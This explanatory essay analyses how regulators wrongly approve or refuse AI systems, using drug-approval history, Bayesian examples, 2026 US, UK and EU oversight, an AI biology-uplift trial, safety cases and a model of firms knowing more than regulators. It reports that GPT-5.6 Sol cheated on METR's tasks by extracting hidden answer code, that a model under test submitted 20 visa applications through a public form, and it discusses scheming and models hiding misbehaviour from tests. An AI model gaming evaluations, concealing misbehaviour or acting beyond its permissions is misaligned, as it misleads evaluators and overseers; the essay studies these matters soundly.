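# How regulators misjudge whether an AI system is dangerous, and what reduces the error

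## The two mistakes a regulator can make about an AI system

Governments check many risky products before the public can use them. In the United States, a company with a new medicine must test it and send the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether the company may sell it. Aircraft makers go through a similar process. Since 2023 a few governments have begun to check AI systems too, mainly frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. A regulator, in the broad sense, is any public body that can clear, delay or halt an AI system, by law or in practice.

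A regulator can let a dangerous system reach users or stay in use, which is a mistaken approval, or it can block or delay an acceptably safe system, which is a mistaken refusal. Either mistake can come from inaction as well as from a decision about release. An agency that learns of a serious fault a year after release and does nothing has made a mistaken approval. If it takes six months too long to clear a safe system, it has made a mistaken refusal, even though the system is eventually released.

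The two terms describe how a decision turned out, so a regulator can weigh all the evidence properly and still clear a dangerous system. They apply to a particular release, because the same model may be acceptably safe when released to a few hundred vetted customers with its safeguards on, and dangerous when released to people who can switch them off.

Much of the literature calls these mistakes "Type I" and "Type II" errors, which is confusing because the labels depend on the starting assumption. In statistics, a Type I error means rejecting a starting assumption that is true, and a Type II error means keeping one that is false. Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007) calls approving a bad product a Type I error and rejecting or delaying a good one a Type II error. That fits drug law, which presumes a drug unfit for sale until its maker shows otherwise. An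 engineer who tests an AI model for dangerous capabilities often starts from the opposite assumption, that the model has none. A false alarm about a safe model is then a Type I error, and releasing a dangerous model is a Type II error.

The choice of starting assumption also has legal consequences, because it usually follows the burden of proof. Thin evidence leads to refusal if the developer must show that a system is safe, but to approval if the regulator must show that it is dangerous.

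### Vioxx and beta-blockers

Carpenter and Ting, who built a formal model of how firms and the FDA deal with each other, illustrate each mistake with a drug. Their example of mistaken approval is Vioxx (rofecoxib), an arthritis drug made by Merck. Merck withdrew it worldwide in September 2004, after a trial in patients with colon polyps showed that those taking it had heart attacks and strokes at twice the rate of the control group. Soon afterwards the FDA published a memorandum by one of its epidemiologists, David Graham, suggesting that the use of Vioxx instead of other drugs in its class had caused 27,000 to 55,000 deaths between 1999 and 2003. Carpenter and Ting describe the memorandum as controversial.

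Carpenter and Ting's example of a mistaken refusal is the late arrival of beta-blockers in the United States. These drugs reduce the heart's workload by blocking the receptors that adrenaline binds to. William Wardell, a physician who testified to Congress about drug approval in 1979, estimated that the delay of one beta-blocker, alprenolol, had caused over 10,000 American deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting find his claim plausible, but they note that he made it "without a rigorous statistical methodology" and that they know of no attempt to replicate it. Hilts later gave a lower number of deaths and put less of the blame on the FDA, but they think his account is also thin on detail.

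Spread over five years, Graham's range comes to roughly 5,000 to 11,000 deaths a year. If Wardell was roughly right, the lack of beta-blockers killed people at about the same rate as Vioxx. The evidence on Vioxx is stronger, though. A controlled trial exposed the drug's danger, even if the death toll remained in dispute, whereas the beta-blocker figure depends on a guess about what would have happened if the FDA had acted sooner. The comparison shows only that refusing a drug can also lead to deaths, and that their number is hard to establish. The two mistakes also harm different people. Carpenter and Ting observe that groups representing patients with a disease may push for faster approval, while consumer safety groups may prefer slower approval.

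### Who judges frontier models at the end of 2026

No regulator in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union has to approve a frontier model, or any other general-purpose model, before its release, the way the FDA has to approve a new drug. Several public bodies still test models, and some can stop one.

The main civilian tester of AI models in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it examine their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated agreements that dated from 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. All five companies take part voluntarily. The centre had no permanent legal standing at the time, and it cannot forbid a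 release.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Its agreements also cover testing after release. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see what a model could do for someone who had bypassed its safeguards. To judge whether the protected product is safe to sell, an evaluator also needs evidence about the safeguards themselves.

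Between the spring and October, the centre was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a press report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described an office with an acting director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House.

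On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (EO 14409), which set up a separate, voluntary government assessment of frontier models' cyber capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes its terms. National security officials build classified benchmarks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. The government then asks the developer of a covered model for up to 30 days' access before the model goes to "trusted partners", a group meant to include firms that run critical infrastructure. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) reported that the White House finished the framework by its August deadline. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026)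 found that the White House had not released the text.

Under this arrangement, a mistaken approval could happen before the 30 days begin. If a dangerous model falls below the classified threshold, the government has no reason under the order to ask for early access. The order's benchmarks also don't help identify biological dangers, which CAISI tests for separately.

On 12 June 2026 the US government sent Anthropic an export-control directive that suspended all access by foreign nationals to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for every user. Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026) reports the company's side in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*. Anthropic believed that officials were worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It called the problem minor, said that other public models could do the same things without a workaround, and said it had spent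 thousands of hours testing the safeguards with the US government, the British institute and others before release. The directive was a mistaken refusal if that account is right, but the release was a mistaken approval if officials had seen a serious danger that Anthropic underrated. The government did not explain its concern in detail in its letter, so outsiders had little basis for judging which reading was correct.

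Since October the White House has added demands on developers but has given little sign of how it would enforce them. Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form. The administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that companies must report such incidents and remedy them. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported the change. According to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, the task force named no penalties. It is temporary and has 120 days to produce recommendations (TechRadar, *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*).

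On 3 December, six companies that had signed a voluntary accord with the White House met officials. They agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a board committee review by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors will answer to the companies that hire them, and these commitments give no public body new power to stop a model's release.

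The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, also tests frontier models and has no power to block them. Its influence depends on developers giving it access and acting on what it finds.

The European Commission has more formal authority. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that deal with general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It can also fine providers that do not comply. But the Act does not require developers to get clearance for these models before releasing them, so a mistaken approval would usually mean leaving a dangerous model on the market.

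### The same test result can justify opposite decisions

Even if one of these bodies had full power to decide, honest staff and a fairly good test, it would still face a difficulty. A small example with invented numbers illustrates it.

The test catches 80% of dangerous systems, so the other 20% pass. It wrongly flags 10% of safe systems, so 90% of those pass. If a new system passes, how likely is it to be dangerous?

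The answer depends on how likely danger was before the test, a figure that statisticians call the prior. Writing *p* for the prior, Bayes' rule gives:

chance of danger after a pass = 0.2*p* / (0.2*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*))

It is easier to see with a thousand systems. If 5% are dangerous, there are 50 dangerous systems and 950 safe ones. The test passes 10 of the dangerous systems and 855 of the safe ones. Of the 865 that pass, 10 are dangerous, which is 1.2%. The same calculation for three priors gives these results:

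| Chance of danger before the test | Dangerous systems that pass, per 1,000 tested | Safe systems that pass, per 1,000 tested | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 891 | 0.2% | 7.5% |
| 5% | 10 | 855 | 1.2% | 30% |
| 20% | 40 | 720 | 5.3% | 67% |

To turn a probability into a decision, the regulator also has to judge how bad a mistaken approval is. Suppose releasing a safe system does 1 unit of good and releasing a dangerous one does 50 units of harm. If *q* is the chance, given the test result, that the system is dangerous, approval does more good than harm on average when (1 − *q*) × 1 is greater than *q* × 50, which means *q* must be below 1/51, or just under 2%.

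A regulator who started at 1% or 5% should therefore approve the system that passed, and one who started at 20% should refuse it. Both are reasoning correctly, even though they have the same test result, agree on how accurate the test is, and care equally about harm.

The test can change a regulator's decision only if their prior probability that the system is dangerous is between about 0.25% and about 8%. Above that range, the regulator should refuse approval even if the system passes, and below it, they should approve the system even if the test flags it.

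A better test widens the range. If it caught 93% of dangerous systems and still wrongly flagged 10% of safe ones, a pass would be just enough to justify approving a system with a 20% prior probability of being dangerous. Adding a second test as good as the original would also justify approval, since passing both would lower that probability to 1.2%, but only if the tests fail independently. If both miss the same kind of danger, the second pass adds little evidence of safety.

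Making the existing test stricter is a less certain gain, because whether it reduces the total loss again depends on the prior. Suppose the regulator approves every system that passes the test and refuses the rest. It then lowers the threshold for raising a flag, so that the test catches 95% of dangerous systems but wrongly flags 30% of safe ones. With a prior of 5%, mistaken approvals fall from 10 per thousand systems to 2.5, and mistaken refusals rise from 95 to 285. If each mistaken approval counts as 50 and each mistaken refusal as 1, the total loss drops from 595 to 410. With a prior of 1%, the same change raises the loss from 199 to 322.

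A regulator that does everything right will still approve some dangerous systems. With a 5% prior and the original test, 10 dangerous systems in every thousand pass, and approving the systems that pass is still the correct policy. A single disaster after approval is therefore weak evidence that the regulator judged badly.

Any regulator of AI first needs a prior probability that a system is dangerous, an accuracy figure for the test and a weight for harm, and it cannot simply look them up. Four views of regulatory error differ on where the problem lies.

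One view is that the evidence cannot settle the prior, so informed people can defend either 1% or 20%, and the example shows that this difference is enough to reverse the decision. Another is that the developer knows more about the system than the regulator does. For instance, if a developer has tuned its model to the test, the test might catch 40% of dangerous systems when the regulator believes it catches 80%. With a prior of 5%, the chance of danger after a pass is then 3.4%, which makes approval the wrong decision even though it looked right to the regulator.

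The remaining views concern how much weight officials give to harm. A regulator that has come to serve the industry it oversees may act as though harm were only 10 times the benefit, when the public would say 50. The threshold for approval then rises from 2% to about 9%, and the regulator approves the system with a 20% prior. Officials who expect blame for the disasters they permit, but none for the benefits they delay, may act as though harm were 500 times the benefit. The threshold then falls to just under 0.2%, and a system that began with a 1% chance of danger stays off the market even though it passed.

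## The view that the evidence cannot settle whether a system is dangerous

An honest, well-informed regulator that is independent of industry can still approve a dangerous system, because the evidence may be ambiguous. Evidence is ambiguous when even the odds of harm are unknown, so informed people can defend very different estimates of the danger. In the worked example above, priors of 1% and 20% led to opposite decisions on the same test result, and under ambiguity nobody can show which prior is correct.

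Daniel Carpenter, who built the formal model of drug approval with Ting, has asked whether regulators could approve AI models the way the FDA approves drugs. In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, an essay he marked as preliminary, Carpenter (2024) uses the term "approval regulation" for the FDA's combination of compulsory testing and a veto over sale. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) published a revised version, *An FDA for AI?*, later that year. Both versions list the conditions that make drug approval workable and compare them with those in AI.

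### What drug approval depends on

A drug regulator approves a specific molecule, which is the same in every patient, so it can pool results from thousands of people. A frontier model is harder to define as a product because others can change it after release. A customer can train it further on new data or connect it to tools that let it do more, and either step can make it more dangerous. The regulator then has to decide which changes create a new product. Carpenter sees a risk of mistaken approval either way. If the rules cover too many variants, inspectors have less time for each and miss dangers, and if they cover too few, some dangerous variants escape review.

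Drug approval also needs an identifiable firm to sponsor each application and answer for the testing and for what happens after the sale. This condition fits frontier AI better. Training a leading model is so expensive that few companies can do it, and CAISI's agreements in May 2026 covered just five developers. But the company that offers a model to the public may not have built it, and may lack the money or inside knowledge to test it properly. The regulator also has to be able to see that the tests took place, and even the FDA struggles with this. Carpenter cites a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies.

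Carpenter is most doubtful about the next condition, a known list of harms with a probability for each. Many drugs can damage the liver, for example, and doctors know how to recognise that damage, count the cases and predict what will happen to the patients. This knowledge took a century or more to build.

He uses a simple model from insurance to show what a regulator needs to know. Let *N*(*t*) be the number of harmful events up to time *t*, and let *Y* be the cost of each one. The total harm is then:

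*X*(*t*) = *Y*₁ + *Y*₂ + … + *Y*<sub>*N*(*t*)</sub>

If harmful events occur at a steady rate λ, and the harm from each doesn't depend on how many there are, the average total harm over a time *t* is λ × *t* × the average harm per event. The regulator therefore needs to estimate both the rate and the average harm per event. For liver damage from a drug, clinical trials and hospital records supply both. For a model that might help someone start a pandemic, there are no past cases to estimate either from.

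In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described a form of uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but cannot give them probabilities. Carpenter thinks the uncertainty about AI may be worse, because the list is incomplete. To get the overall chance of harm, a regulator has to add up the chances of separate events, and it can't include the chance of an event that nobody has thought of. Adding an entry for "everything else" would solve this mathematically, but nobody has the data to estimate its probability.

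People also tend to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen, which the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem. Carpenter and Ezell cite the financial stress tests run before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They see the same weakness in red-teaming, where testers attack a model to find its faults, because testers mostly try attacks they have already imagined.

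Carpenter suggests that experts should describe possible AI disasters in detail before any has happened, much as military planners do in war games. He warns that being able to imagine the end of the world in such an exercise does not justify the strictest possible rule.

He also says that none of this proves approval regulation is impossible for AI. A law can define the product and name a responsible firm, so whether those two conditions are met is partly a political choice. Knowledge of harms takes longer to develop, but regulation itself can help produce it. Under the 1906 drug law, the US government had no power to keep most new drugs off the market. It gained that power in 1938, and reviewing drugs for safety then helped it develop the methods it later used to judge whether drugs worked.

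### Measurements that fit opposite conclusions

Evidence can also be ambiguous about harms that experts have already thought of. One of the most studied is a chatbot helping an untrained person make a dangerous virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested part of this risk in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could use AI models. That group had the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

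The participants worked for eight weeks without human guidance on tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure, chosen in advance, was whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a stand-in virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

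The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Roughly speaking, the data fit any true effect in that range, from AI models cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half.

Some of the other results suggest that the models did help. Of the people with AI models, 69% grew the cells, compared with 55% of those without them, though a gap of that size could be chance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main measure.

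Across the three core tasks, the combined analysis estimated that novices were 1.32 times as likely to succeed with AI as without it, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, between about 4.5% and 15.5% would succeed with it. That range includes both no effect and a doubling, so an official who expected either could keep that view.

The range is wide mainly because few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Experts and experienced forecasters had also guessed too high, at 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

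The trial still makes a tenfold improvement very unlikely for novices using those models. But newer models have replaced them, and the trial did not include trained biologists or people skilled at getting help from AI. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

A larger trial would reduce this kind of ambiguity. In another case, the result depended on how the testers chose to score it. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol kept cheating. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested using the same setup, and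 it worked out the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted it as failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted it as success | Over 270 hours | None reported |

The lowest estimate is about the same as the one for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from earlier in the year, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

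More than one of these methods is defensible. Someone who wants to know whether a model can do the work as set should count cheating as failure, but someone worried about what it could achieve by breaking the rules has reason to count at least some cheating as success. Repeating the same tasks would not settle the matter, though new tasks that the model could not cheat on might.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This method is reasonable for an ordinary new model, but it would work badly for one that broke from the trend, which is the kind a regulator would most want to catch.

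A model may also behave better in tests than in use. METR warned that if future models show fewer signs of misbehaviour, they may have learned to hide it.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a tester sends a model 300 dangerous requests and the model refuses them all. If the model fails to refuse a fraction *f* of such requests, and the trials are independent, the chance that it refuses all 300 is (1 − *f*)³⁰⁰. For a failure rate of 1%, that chance is about 4.9%.

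By the usual convention, a test rules out a failure rate only if that rate would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time. So 300 trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. If users sent the model a million dangerous requests, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 harmful answers.

After *n* trials without a failure, the highest failure rate that remains plausible is about 3/*n*. A tester therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to rule out a rate of one in 10,000, and about three million to rule out one in a million.

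These figures assume that each trial gives new information. If the 300 requests are rewordings of the same ten, the test may give little more information than ten trials, and ten clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) mentions the space shuttle Challenger, which had nine successful launches before it was destroyed in 1986. Taken alone, nine successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%.

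The test requests also have to resemble the ones people will send after release. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argue that AI testing differs most from crash testing in this respect. An engineer knows from physics that a car that withstands a crash at 50 km/h will also withstand one at a lower speed. No comparable theory links a language model's answer to one question with its answer to another.

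They illustrate the problem with a talking toy that has to refuse dangerous requests. If every dangerous request in the test contains the word "help", the toy could pass by refusing any request with that word. It might then answer a child who asks for bomb-making instructions without saying "help".

Stanovsky and colleagues go too far when they conclude that no test of such a model, however large, can show how it will behave in future. A regulator who tests the model on a random sample of real requests learns something about how it will handle similar ones, even if nobody understands how it works. The paper's argument is much stronger for requests unlike those in the sample, and people who want to misuse the model will look for such requests.

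### How an unclear result becomes an approval

Ambiguity alone doesn't explain why a regulator should approve a system, since an unclear result is just as good a reason to refuse. The decision depends on who has the burden of proof.

Consider a regulator that had to decide whether to approve the models in the biology trial using only that trial, and that could block a model only if a trial showed a statistically significant increase in novices' success. The trial showed none, so the regulator would have to approve the models. But a trial of this size would miss a real doubling of the odds about 64% of the time, so under this rule the regulator would often approve models that gave substantial help. The official finding would be only that nobody had shown the model to be dangerous, but its effect would be to clear the model for release.

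If the developer instead has to show that its model raises novices' success by no more than half, the same trial leads to refusal, because the data are compatible with an increase of up to 2.62 times. This rule has a drawback too, since the trial would probably lead to the refusal of a model that gave no help at all. By a rough calculation, a model with no effect would need a trial with about 660 people in each group, more than eight times the size of the real one, to have an even chance of passing.

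Ambiguity therefore produces mistaken approvals when release is the default, as it is for frontier models.

### Whether to wait for better evidence

One response is to delay regulation until the evidence improves. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI models, saying that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. Casper and colleagues argue that requiring too high a standard of evidence can prevent the evidence from appearing.

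People who hold this view argue that the existing evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to publish about their own systems. Researchers study harms that are easy to measure more than others, and harms that have never happened leave no data. A government that waits for proof will therefore tend to neglect the dangers this evidence misses, however serious they are.

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning the release of a certain model. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register large models, assess the risks or report incidents. They say weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

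Casper and colleagues support this with historical examples. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should not act on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence, and opponents of climate policy later made similar appeals. These examples show that industries can exploit demands for proof. They don't show how often such demands are mistaken, because Casper and colleagues chose cases where the danger turned out to be real. A fair estimate would also have to count warnings that proved false.

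The opposing camp stresses the harm of acting too early. Casper and colleagues quote Bommasani and others, who argue that evidence of the risks should meet a high standard before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily. Casper and colleagues also quote Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers who say there are no past data for checking estimates of the risk from human-level AI. On this view, a government that acts on such estimates may block useful systems for no good reason. The delay of beta-blockers may have done this in medicine, and the suspension of Fable 5 may have done it in AI, if Anthropic's account is right.

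The two sides agree more than they first appear to. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify delaying a ban, and they report that Bommasani's group also favours a registry and incident reporting. The two sides still disagree, mainly about whether the law should require these measures and how much they would cost. Casper and colleagues call the cost of mistakenly requiring a company to register "practically negligible", but they do not measure it.

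Their argument does not by itself justify making developers prove that a model is safe before release. Such a rule can keep a model off the market, so it is substantive by their own definition. To defend it, one must also believe that mistaken approvals do far more damage than mistaken refusals. With the weights in the earlier example, approval made sense only if the chance of danger was below about 2%. If informed estimates run from 0.2% to 5%, someone has to bring the top of that range down before approval makes sense, and the developer is usually best able to do that.

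### Safety cases

The usual proposal for placing this burden on developers is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and it has since spread to fields such as car-making, healthcare and high-rise building. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains how it could work for frontier models. The reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to show otherwise.

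The developer first specifies which model the case covers, who can use it and with what safeguards. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, anyone with a free online account can use the model, and an AI assistant reports suspicious activity to staff. The case allows for some later improvement in the model's abilities, but once the model improves beyond that, the developer has to write a new case.

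The developer also defines "safe enough". In the sketch, the chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths must stay below one in ten million per year. Direct testing is not a practical way to show this, because by the 3/*n* shortcut it would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event.

Developers therefore have to argue indirectly, and for current models Buhl and colleagues expect most of them to use an "inability argument". The developer claims that the model lacks the abilities needed to cause a disaster, so it could not do so even if it tried or someone tried to make it. The developer names those abilities, sets a limit for each and presents evidence that the model falls short of every limit. The evidence can include test results, expert opinion and reports from outside red-teamers.

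An internal or independent reviewer then checks whether the claims together support the conclusion and whether the evidence supports each claim. The reviewer may also repeat some of the tests. The case then goes to whoever makes the decision, such as the company's board or a regulator. In the nuclear industry, for example, a regulator must approve the safety case before granting a licence. After release, the developer updates the case when circumstances change, for instance when someone discovers a new way around the safeguards.

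Suppose a developer today used the biology trial to argue that its model gives novices no meaningful help. A reviewer could reply that the trial used older models, would probably not have detected a doubling of the odds, and provides little evidence about people with training. The developer would then have to find better evidence, add safeguards or limit who can use the model. If the regulator had to prove danger instead, each of those gaps would count in the developer's favour.

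The people who write safety cases usually want to conclude that the system is safe, so they may look harder for evidence of safety than for evidence of danger. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) includes a checklist of common faults, such as failing to look for evidence against the claim and assuming, openly or not, the conclusion that the case is supposed to prove. Separate cases for the same model can also rest on contradictory assumptions.

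Untested assumptions are a particular danger because each one adds to the chance that the conclusion is wrong. If a case depends on ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. A reader who checks the claims one at a time could find every one convincing and still be wrong to accept the conclusion.

Some of these problems have already appeared in a safety case by Google DeepMind, which argued that a model was not capable of scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers while appearing to cooperate. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of that argument. The reviewers praised the safety case as an example to learn from but found gaps that were important given how much could depend on the decision. They blamed the immaturity of the field more than the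 company. Their review shows that outsiders can find weaknesses in a written argument, but it can't show how many remained.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, although most practitioners believe they do. Critics say safety cases create false confidence because good ones are very hard to write and review. Inability arguments, which claim a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities, will also stop working once models have those abilities. Developers will then have to show that their safeguards hold or that the model can be trusted, and there is no established way of showing either. Buhl and colleagues think developers should start writing safety cases now, but decision-makers should not rely on them until the methods are more robust.

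A developer can take on part of this burden without a full safety case. In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company treated it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a level at which its policy requires extra safeguards. OpenAI defines that level as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It said it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this, and that it was acting as a precaution.

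OpenAI treated uncertainty as a reason for caution. It could release the system with more protection, so it did not have to choose between releasing it freely and holding it back. The biology trial was under way that summer, and the models its participants used included others from OpenAI. The trial's results neither confirmed the rating nor showed it to be unnecessary. OpenAI took the precaution voluntarily.

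## The view that developers know what regulators do not

OpenAI could judge the dangers of ChatGPT agent better than any outsider because it had built the system and could test it however it liked. Regulators may mistakenly approve some systems because of this information asymmetry. It differs from ambiguity in that the developer may have a fairly good idea of the danger, even though the official who has to decide does not.

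Customers are unlikely to make up for what regulators do not know. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that markets reward safe products only if buyers can tell which ones are safe. Airline passengers cannot inspect aviation software, and buyers of complex AI systems are in much the same position. A firm also has less reason to prevent harm to people who never buy its product, since harming them may not reduce its sales.

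### A model of a firm that knows more than its regulator

In Carpenter and Ting's model of drug approval, the firm knows more about its product than the regulator does. The product's quality, *x*, is a number between 0 and 1 that nobody knows exactly. The firm starts with a private estimate, as if it had already run *n* trials that the regulator never saw. A "high type" firm saw *m* successes in those trials, and a "low type" saw one fewer. The regulator knows *n*, *m* and the share of firms that are high types, but not which type it is facing.

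The firm can submit the product for approval, give up, or run an experiment that succeeds with probability *x*. It can run up to two experiments, and everyone sees the results. Each experiment has a cost, and so does submission. If the regulator approves the product, the firm gains *x* and the regulator gains *x* − *k*, where *k* is the regulator's standard. If the regulator refuses, neither gains anything. The firm would therefore want to sell some products that the regulator wants to keep off the market.

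After each experiment, both sides update their estimates. The expected quality is the number of successes so far, including the private ones, divided by the number of trials so far. Take *n* = 10, with three private successes for the high type, two for the low type, and a standard of 0.32:

| Public results | Expected quality, high type | Expected quality, low type | Regulator approves if |
|---|---|---|---|
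| None | 0.300 | 0.200 | Never |
| One failure | 0.273 | 0.182 | Never |
| One success | 0.364 | 0.273 | The high type is at least 52% likely |
| One success and one failure | 0.333 | 0.250 | The high type is at least 84% likely |
| Two successes | 0.417 | 0.333 | Always |

The 52% comes from averaging the two types. If *q* is the chance that the firm is a high type, the product's expected quality after one success is 0.364*q* + 0.273(1 − *q*), which reaches 0.32 when *q* is 0.52.

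The regulator easily keeps out the worst products. No firm can win approval without at least one success, so a firm whose experiments all fail withdraws and saves the cost of submission. A low type with one success is harder to stop because it has the same public record as a high type with one success.

Suppose 30% of firms are high types. Their first experiment succeeds more often, so they make up 39% of the firms with one success. That is below the 52% needed to justify approval, so if all of those firms submitted, the regulator should refuse them all. But if only high types submitted, the regulator should approve them all, and then the low types would submit too.

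The model has an equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy. In it, low types with one success submit about 59% of the time and otherwise run another experiment. High types now make up exactly 52% of submissions, which leaves the regulator indifferent between approval and refusal. The regulator approves some submissions at random, just often enough to leave those low types indifferent between submitting and running another experiment. A firm that cannot predict how a review will go faces similar odds, even though real officials do not decide at random.

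If an experiment costs 0.002 and submission costs 0.15, in the same units as quality, the regulator approves about 73% of these submissions. Of every 100, it approves 38 from high types and 35 from low types, so nearly half of the approved products are below standard. It refuses 14 from high types and 13 from low types. The average quality of the approved products is exactly 0.32, so the regulator does no better on these submissions than if it had refused them all.

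In another equilibrium, every firm whose first experiment succeeds runs a second before submitting. If the second fails, the regulator approves only when it is at least 84% confident that it is facing a high type, so at most 16% of those approvals are below standard. The longer testing reduces mistaken approvals but delays good products.

Carpenter and Ting count an approval as a mistake if the regulator would have refused the product had it known the firm's type. They would not count the approval of a high-type product as an error, even if the product turned out badly. By this definition, every mistake in the model comes from information asymmetry, and the regulator would make none if it knew the firm's type and could run experiments itself.

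### Which firms get bad products through

The model also predicts that when testing is short, mistaken approvals should be more common among large, experienced firms, because they usually have the lowest testing costs. After one success, a low-type firm can submit at once or test again in the hope of a second. If testing is cheap, the firm has less reason to submit early, so the regulator can approve early submissions more often without attracting too many bad ones. But some bad ones still arrive, and a higher approval rate lets more of them through.

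The prediction reverses when testing is long. A firm that pays for a second experiment after its first has failed shows some confidence in its product, and it shows more if the experiment is expensive. The regulator can therefore place more trust in firms with high testing costs, which are usually smaller, and approve more of their products, including more bad ones.

Both effects are modest in the worked example. Raising the cost of an experiment from zero to the highest level the model allows lowers the approval rate after one success by about 1.4 percentage points and raises the rate after a failure followed by a success by about 8 points.

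In the model, a higher submission cost also leads to more mistaken approvals, because the regulator takes a firm's willingness to pay it as a sign of quality and approves more readily. Cutting the paperwork should therefore reduce mistaken approvals.

### What the FDA's record shows

Carpenter and Ting looked for these patterns in FDA-approved drugs. They used the number of drugs a firm had previously taken into clinical development as a sign of low testing costs. They identified bad approvals in two ways.

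The first measure came from the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. It had examined drugs approved between 1976 and 1985 and described any serious changes to their labels after approval, such as warnings about new side effects. Carpenter and Ting counted the lines of text describing these changes for 196 drugs, half of which had at least one. The second measure was based on what happened abroad to 1,071 drugs approved more recently. Of these, 6.1% were later withdrawn in at least one highly developed country, and 2.9% had never reached the market in five or more such countries.

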